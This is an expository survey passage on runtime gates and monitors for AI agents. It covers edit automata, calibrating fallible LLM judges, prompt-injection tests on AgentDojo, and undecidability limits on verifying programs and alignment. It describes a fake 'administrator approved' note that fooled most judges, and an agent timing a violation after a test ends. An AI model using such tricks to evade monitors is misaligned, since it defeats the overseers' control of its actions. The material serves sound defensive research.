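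An edit automaton can hold an action back and release it later. In a market where customers must pay for the apples they take, it holds back "take 5 apples" until the customer pays for five, then releases both actions together. If the customer does something else first, the automaton issues a warning instead of releasing the "take" action. If every run ends, this method can enforce any computable rule about single runs, because the automaton can hold back every action until the whole sequence complies.

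Endless runs are harder to handle, but Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that edit automata can still enforce infinite renewal properties, which include every safety property and some liveness properties. Falcone and colleagues explain that every endless run that complies with such a property has infinitely many compliant prefixes. On such a run, the automaton therefore always reaches another point where it can release the actions it is holding.

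The rule that every payment is eventually confirmed belongs to this class if one confirmation covers all earlier payments. But the office's version requires a separate confirmation for each invoice. Suppose the agent always pays the next invoice before confirming the previous one. The agent confirms every payment, but from the first payment on, one is always outstanding, so an automaton that waits for a compliant prefix releases nothing. The automaton could instead release each payment together with its confirmation, but only if the order of payments doesn't matter.

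Holding payments back may also be impossible, because an agent usually reads the result of one tool call before it makes the next. The office agent would wait for the bank's receipt before confirming the payment, but the gate would hold the payment until the agent had confirmed it, so neither could proceed. The gate could return an invented receipt, but then the agent would plan its next steps around a payment that might still fail. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if the program may do anything and the gate must pass on each compliant action before it receives the next, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties.

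An irreversible payment leaves such a gate with two bad options:

- If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was going to confirm it.
- If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the gate can't take the money back.

The office can solve this in practice by having the gate itself send a confirmation right after each payment. The agent may then send a second one, so this works only if duplicates are harmless. Ligatti and colleagues use the same idea for a San Francisco cable car, where a passenger must show a ticket but may show it twice. Their gate inserts the ticket-showing action whenever someone boards without having shown a ticket.

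Knowing something about the program also lets a gate enforce more requirements. In another of their examples, a program must close all its files before it exits. A gate that can only end runs can't normally enforce this, since an open file breaks the rule until the program closes it. But if engineers have inserted a "close" command at every exit, the gate can let the program open files. Likewise, if the payment software provably sends a confirmation after each payment, the gate can let payments through.

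### Gates for AI agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents that use tools. The gate may allow a call, block it or replace it with another. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. It must not send personal data to unapproved recipients, exceed a daily limit on transfers to any one person, or send anything after the user revokes its access.

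A gate with reliable labels can enforce exactly those safety properties that permit at least one run and whose good behaviour it can recognise with the memory it has. It can't enforce a non-safety property, because some run breaks the rule without having a bad prefix, such as a run in which the agent never confirms a payment. At every step of that run, the actions so far could still be the beginning of a compliant run, which the gate must not interfere with. The gate decides from the past alone, so it allows each next action and therefore the whole violating run. This remains true if the gate decides at random.

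The condition on memory matters for policies that require counting. Ray's gates can store a limited number of values and keep a separate counter for each recipient, which is enough for the transfer limit and the revocation rule.

Someone writing a policy may also want to know whether it can ever block anything, since a mistaken rule might never apply. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every policy if policies may use two counters that can go up or down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so answering the question would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. The question is decidable, though it may take a lot of computation, if counters only go up, each is compared only with fixed numbers, and each recipient has separate counters. Once a counter passes the largest number it is compared with, its exact value no longer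 matters, so there are finitely many cases to check. Spending caps fit this restricted form, but a policy that subtracts refunds from the total does not.

### When the gate relies on a fallible judge

The email policy needs a judge that recognises personal data, and judges make mistakes. If the gate blocks more messages, it misses fewer violations but also blocks more harmless messages. A classical result by Neyman and Pearson shows how to keep false blocks to a minimum for a given miss rate. The gate ranks messages by how many times more likely their scores are for violations than for harmless messages, then blocks from the top of the list down until the miss rate is low enough.

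For example, a judge might rate 60% of violating emails "high", 30% "medium" and 10% "low", and 10% of harmless emails "high", 20% "medium" and 70% "low".

| What the gate blocks | Violations missed | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 10% |
| High, and half of the medium ones at random | 25% | 20% |
| High and medium | 10% | 30% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

No gate that uses only these ratings can do better at any of the four miss rates. Improving the trade-off requires more information, for example from a second judge that detects something different.

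In practice, nobody knows these percentages exactly, so Ray sets the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses a sample of known violations to guarantee that the average miss rate stays within a set limit. The guarantee holds only if later violations resemble the sample, and the method may meet it by blocking everything.

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. The chance that a judge scored a random attack above a random task ranged from 66% to 86%. Calibrating for a 5% miss rate made every judge block everything. For Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, a 10% target meant blocking 78% of the harmless tasks. At a 20% target, the measured miss rate was 13.8%, but its uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so Ray doesn't count the target as met.

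The small sample alone can explain the result at 5%. With n known violations, the standard formula can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), even for a perfect judge. Ray calibrated on half of the 35 attacks at a time, which puts the limit at about 5.3%. Calibrating each action separately requires much larger samples for longer runs. To keep the chance of any miss in a 20-action run below 5%, the office would need a miss rate of 0.25% per action, and so at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole recorded runs avoids the need for this larger sample.

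A judge can also fail to account for a relevant fact, such as where an instruction came from. In another test, Ray used pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same instruction, and changed only whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the untrusted version as more dangerous in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion in 50%, which is chance.

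Attackers can exploit such weaknesses. When Ray added a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate clearly rose for eight of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Calibration on ordinary violations does not protect against this. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by η at each of H actions, the guaranteed limit on unsafe runs rises from δ to δ + Hη.

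### When blocking changes what the agent does next

All these scores describe actions that an agent proposed when nothing was blocking it. Ray uses two imaginary agents to show why such scores may be a poor guide to how a monitor that blocks would perform. Each agent acts twice, its first action is a violation half the time, and the judge can't tell violations from harmless actions. If the gate allows the first action, the second is always harmless, so the two agents' unblocked logs look the same. If the gate blocks the first action, agent A's next action is harmless, but agent B's is again a violation half the time.

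To prevent all violations, the gate must block both agents' first action. After that, it doesn't need to block A again, but it must also block B's second action. On average, it blocks 0.5 harmless actions per run for A and 1 for B. The office can't detect this difference from logs of runs without blocking, however many it has, so it has to switch the gate on and see what its agent does.

Ray ran an agent that uses a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 949 attack scenarios without a gate and with each of two gates.

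| | No gate | Gate with the 7B judge | Gate with the 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Calls blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The 3B gate prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. The 7B gate's smaller improvement could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7B gate, the figures were 29 and 22.

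Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's behaviour. This is convincing if the agent does exactly the same thing each time it runs without a gate. If its answers vary from run to run, chance could explain some of these cases, and a second set of runs without a gate would show how many.

### Reading the program

Schneider's gate has no information about what else the program might do. A monitor that reads the code has some, as in gray-box monitoring, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program D could, someone could write another program that gives D its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if D predicts that it will stop and stopping if D predicts that it won't. D would be wrong about that program. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result about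 the "halting problem" to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether it has at most 100 states.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI. It assumes that a function is already available to mark each output as acceptable or unacceptable for its input. Even with this function, no verifier can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs are acceptable. A system could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on its own code and then produce outputs that make the verifier's answer wrong.

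Melo and colleagues stress that this holds for arbitrary systems and that engineers can choose what to build. A typical neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each output, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, a verifier could in principle check all 2^L of them, but this is impractical for inputs of any useful length. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest applying the function to each output as the system runs and replacing any unacceptable output with an acceptable one. The guarantee this gate provides doesn't depend on understanding the network.

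An agent calls its network in a loop that may never end, so Melo and colleagues would force the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. The function also has to account for earlier outputs, or the agent could exceed a spending cap through a series of small payments.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking a finite system covers only that system. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether the next version will still be safe. This objection is sound for a certificate based on the network's code, but weaker against a gate on the outputs, which works the same way for the next version as long as the system can't rewrite the gate.

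### "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe"

Many agents write code, so the office may need to judge programs that nobody designed for verification. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether a program may run. The paper treats violations and compliance separately. A procedure "confirms" a group of programs if it eventually accepts every program in the group and never accepts one outside it, though it may run forever on those outside.

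| Requirement | Can a procedure confirm all violating programs? | Can it confirm all compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| It publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it receives | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |

Violations of a prohibition are easy to confirm, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the forbidden action occurs. The proof that it can't confirm all compliant programs uses the plan "solve this puzzle, then open the safe":

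1. Take any computation and call it the puzzle. The puzzle has a solution if the computation eventually stops.
2. Write a program that carries out the computation and opens the safe if it stops. This program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution.
3. Suppose that some procedure could confirm every safe program. It would then confirm, for every computation that never stops, that it never stops.
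4. Running a computation confirms that it stops, if it does. By running both procedures side by side, someone could decide for every computation whether it stops, which Turing proved impossible.

For example, the puzzle might be to find an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody had proved it when Pérez-Acle wrote. A proof of the conjecture would also prove that this program is safe.

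Four similar programs deal with the other two requirements:

| Program | If the puzzle has no solution | If it has one |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the puzzle, then publish the secret | No leak | Leak |
| If the secret is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, solve the puzzle, then publish 0 | Leak | No leak |
| On request n, work on the puzzle for n steps, then answer unless it is solved | Answers every request | Ignores all requests from some n on |
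| On any request, solve the puzzle, then answer | Never answers | Answers every request |

No procedure can confirm, for every unsolvable puzzle, that it has no solution, so none can confirm all the cases in the middle column. That column includes compliance and violation for both requirements.

### Why can't the gatekeeper confirm a leak?

This seems to contradict the result that two runs can prove a violation of noninterference, such as one with an offer of 40 and another with an offer of 30 under a different price limit. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper could also confirm that leak by running the program with each secret until the outputs conflict.

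The second program in the table leaks differently. It publishes 0 with one secret and may never publish anything with the other. Pérez-Acle compares the complete outputs and ignores their timing. A program that has published nothing yet may just be slow, and the observer can't see whether it has stopped. The gatekeeper can therefore never establish that the outputs differ.

The earlier form of noninterference compares two runs step by step, so it is violated if one run produces an output at a step where the other is silent. If the office instead compares the replies in order, it can confirm any conflict between two replies, but it can't confirm that the agent will never reply under one of the limits. A rule that ignores missing replies is easier to check, but a supplier might learn something from the silence.

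### What can a gatekeeper still do?

These impossibility results concern procedures that must work for all programs. A gatekeeper can still verify some programs easily. For example, a script that adds up invoices and contains no payment command makes no payments. But Pérez-Acle proves that every reliable set of checks fails to approve some safe program roughly as long as the checks themselves. That program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checks would accept, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. Reliable checks never accept such a certificate, because the program would then be unsafe, so it searches forever and never takes the action.

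A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, provided that the response rule covers a fixed number of requests. To check whether a program opens the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for an hour. Reading the code isn't always faster, because a program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. Any verdict on such a program that arrives well before the hour is up would be wrong, so a gatekeeper that is always right must spend roughly the whole hour on some programs. For the same reason, the finite memory of real computers helps only in theory, since a program with m bits of memory can pass through 2^m states before it repeats one.

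The gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program, though. It needs a checkable list that includes all the programs it is obliged to admit and none that break the rule. Other compliant programs may be on the list or not. The office could oblige its gatekeeper to admit only scripts that follow a fixed template, and reject the rest. Pérez-Acle gives several working examples:

- The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's core, admits only programs it can prove safe.
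- Proof-carrying code arrives with a proof that the receiving computer can check.
- Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, limits the computation in every transaction.

The drawback is that the gatekeeper also rejects some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on tiny models with three to five states, where exact answers are possible. A simple list that admitted only models without the forbidden action accepted 71.9% of the safe three-state models but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. For confidentiality, the acceptance rate of a list that admitted only models that publish nothing fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

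For a prohibition, the office may not need to judge the code, because a gate can block the forbidden action when the program attempts it. A gate can't supply an answer that the program fails to give, so the office would need a template or a proof that guarantees one. For confidentiality, the office can use secure multi-execution, which runs separate copies of the program and withholds the secret from the copy that sends output to outsiders.

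### How often do ordinary programs cause trouble?

Pérez-Acle also tested how often short test runs give the wrong answer, using 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps wrongly passed 30.2%, a test of 16 steps 2.9% and a test of 32 steps 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none of any length. (These figures leave out programs whose true behaviour Pérez-Acle couldn't establish.)

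Pérez-Acle built a program to defeat each of eight gatekeepers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole limit was always right, and the other seven were wrong every time. The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture passed every test up to a million steps. A similar program, which searches for a square of at least one million, failed at step 1,001.

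The confidentiality tests made some errors even in longer runs. From 64 steps on, they wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, all 5,434 wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence under both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was longer when the test stopped. Comparing only the part of the sequence that both runs had published would remove these false alarms, but the test would then miss a program that stops publishing under one of the secrets.

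Random instructions are a poor model of the code that agents write, so the percentages are weak evidence about real scripts. The results still suggest that a short test catches accidental violations fairly well, but an agent that knows the length of the test can wait until it is over before violating the requirement. A gate that stays in place while the script runs doesn't have this weakness.
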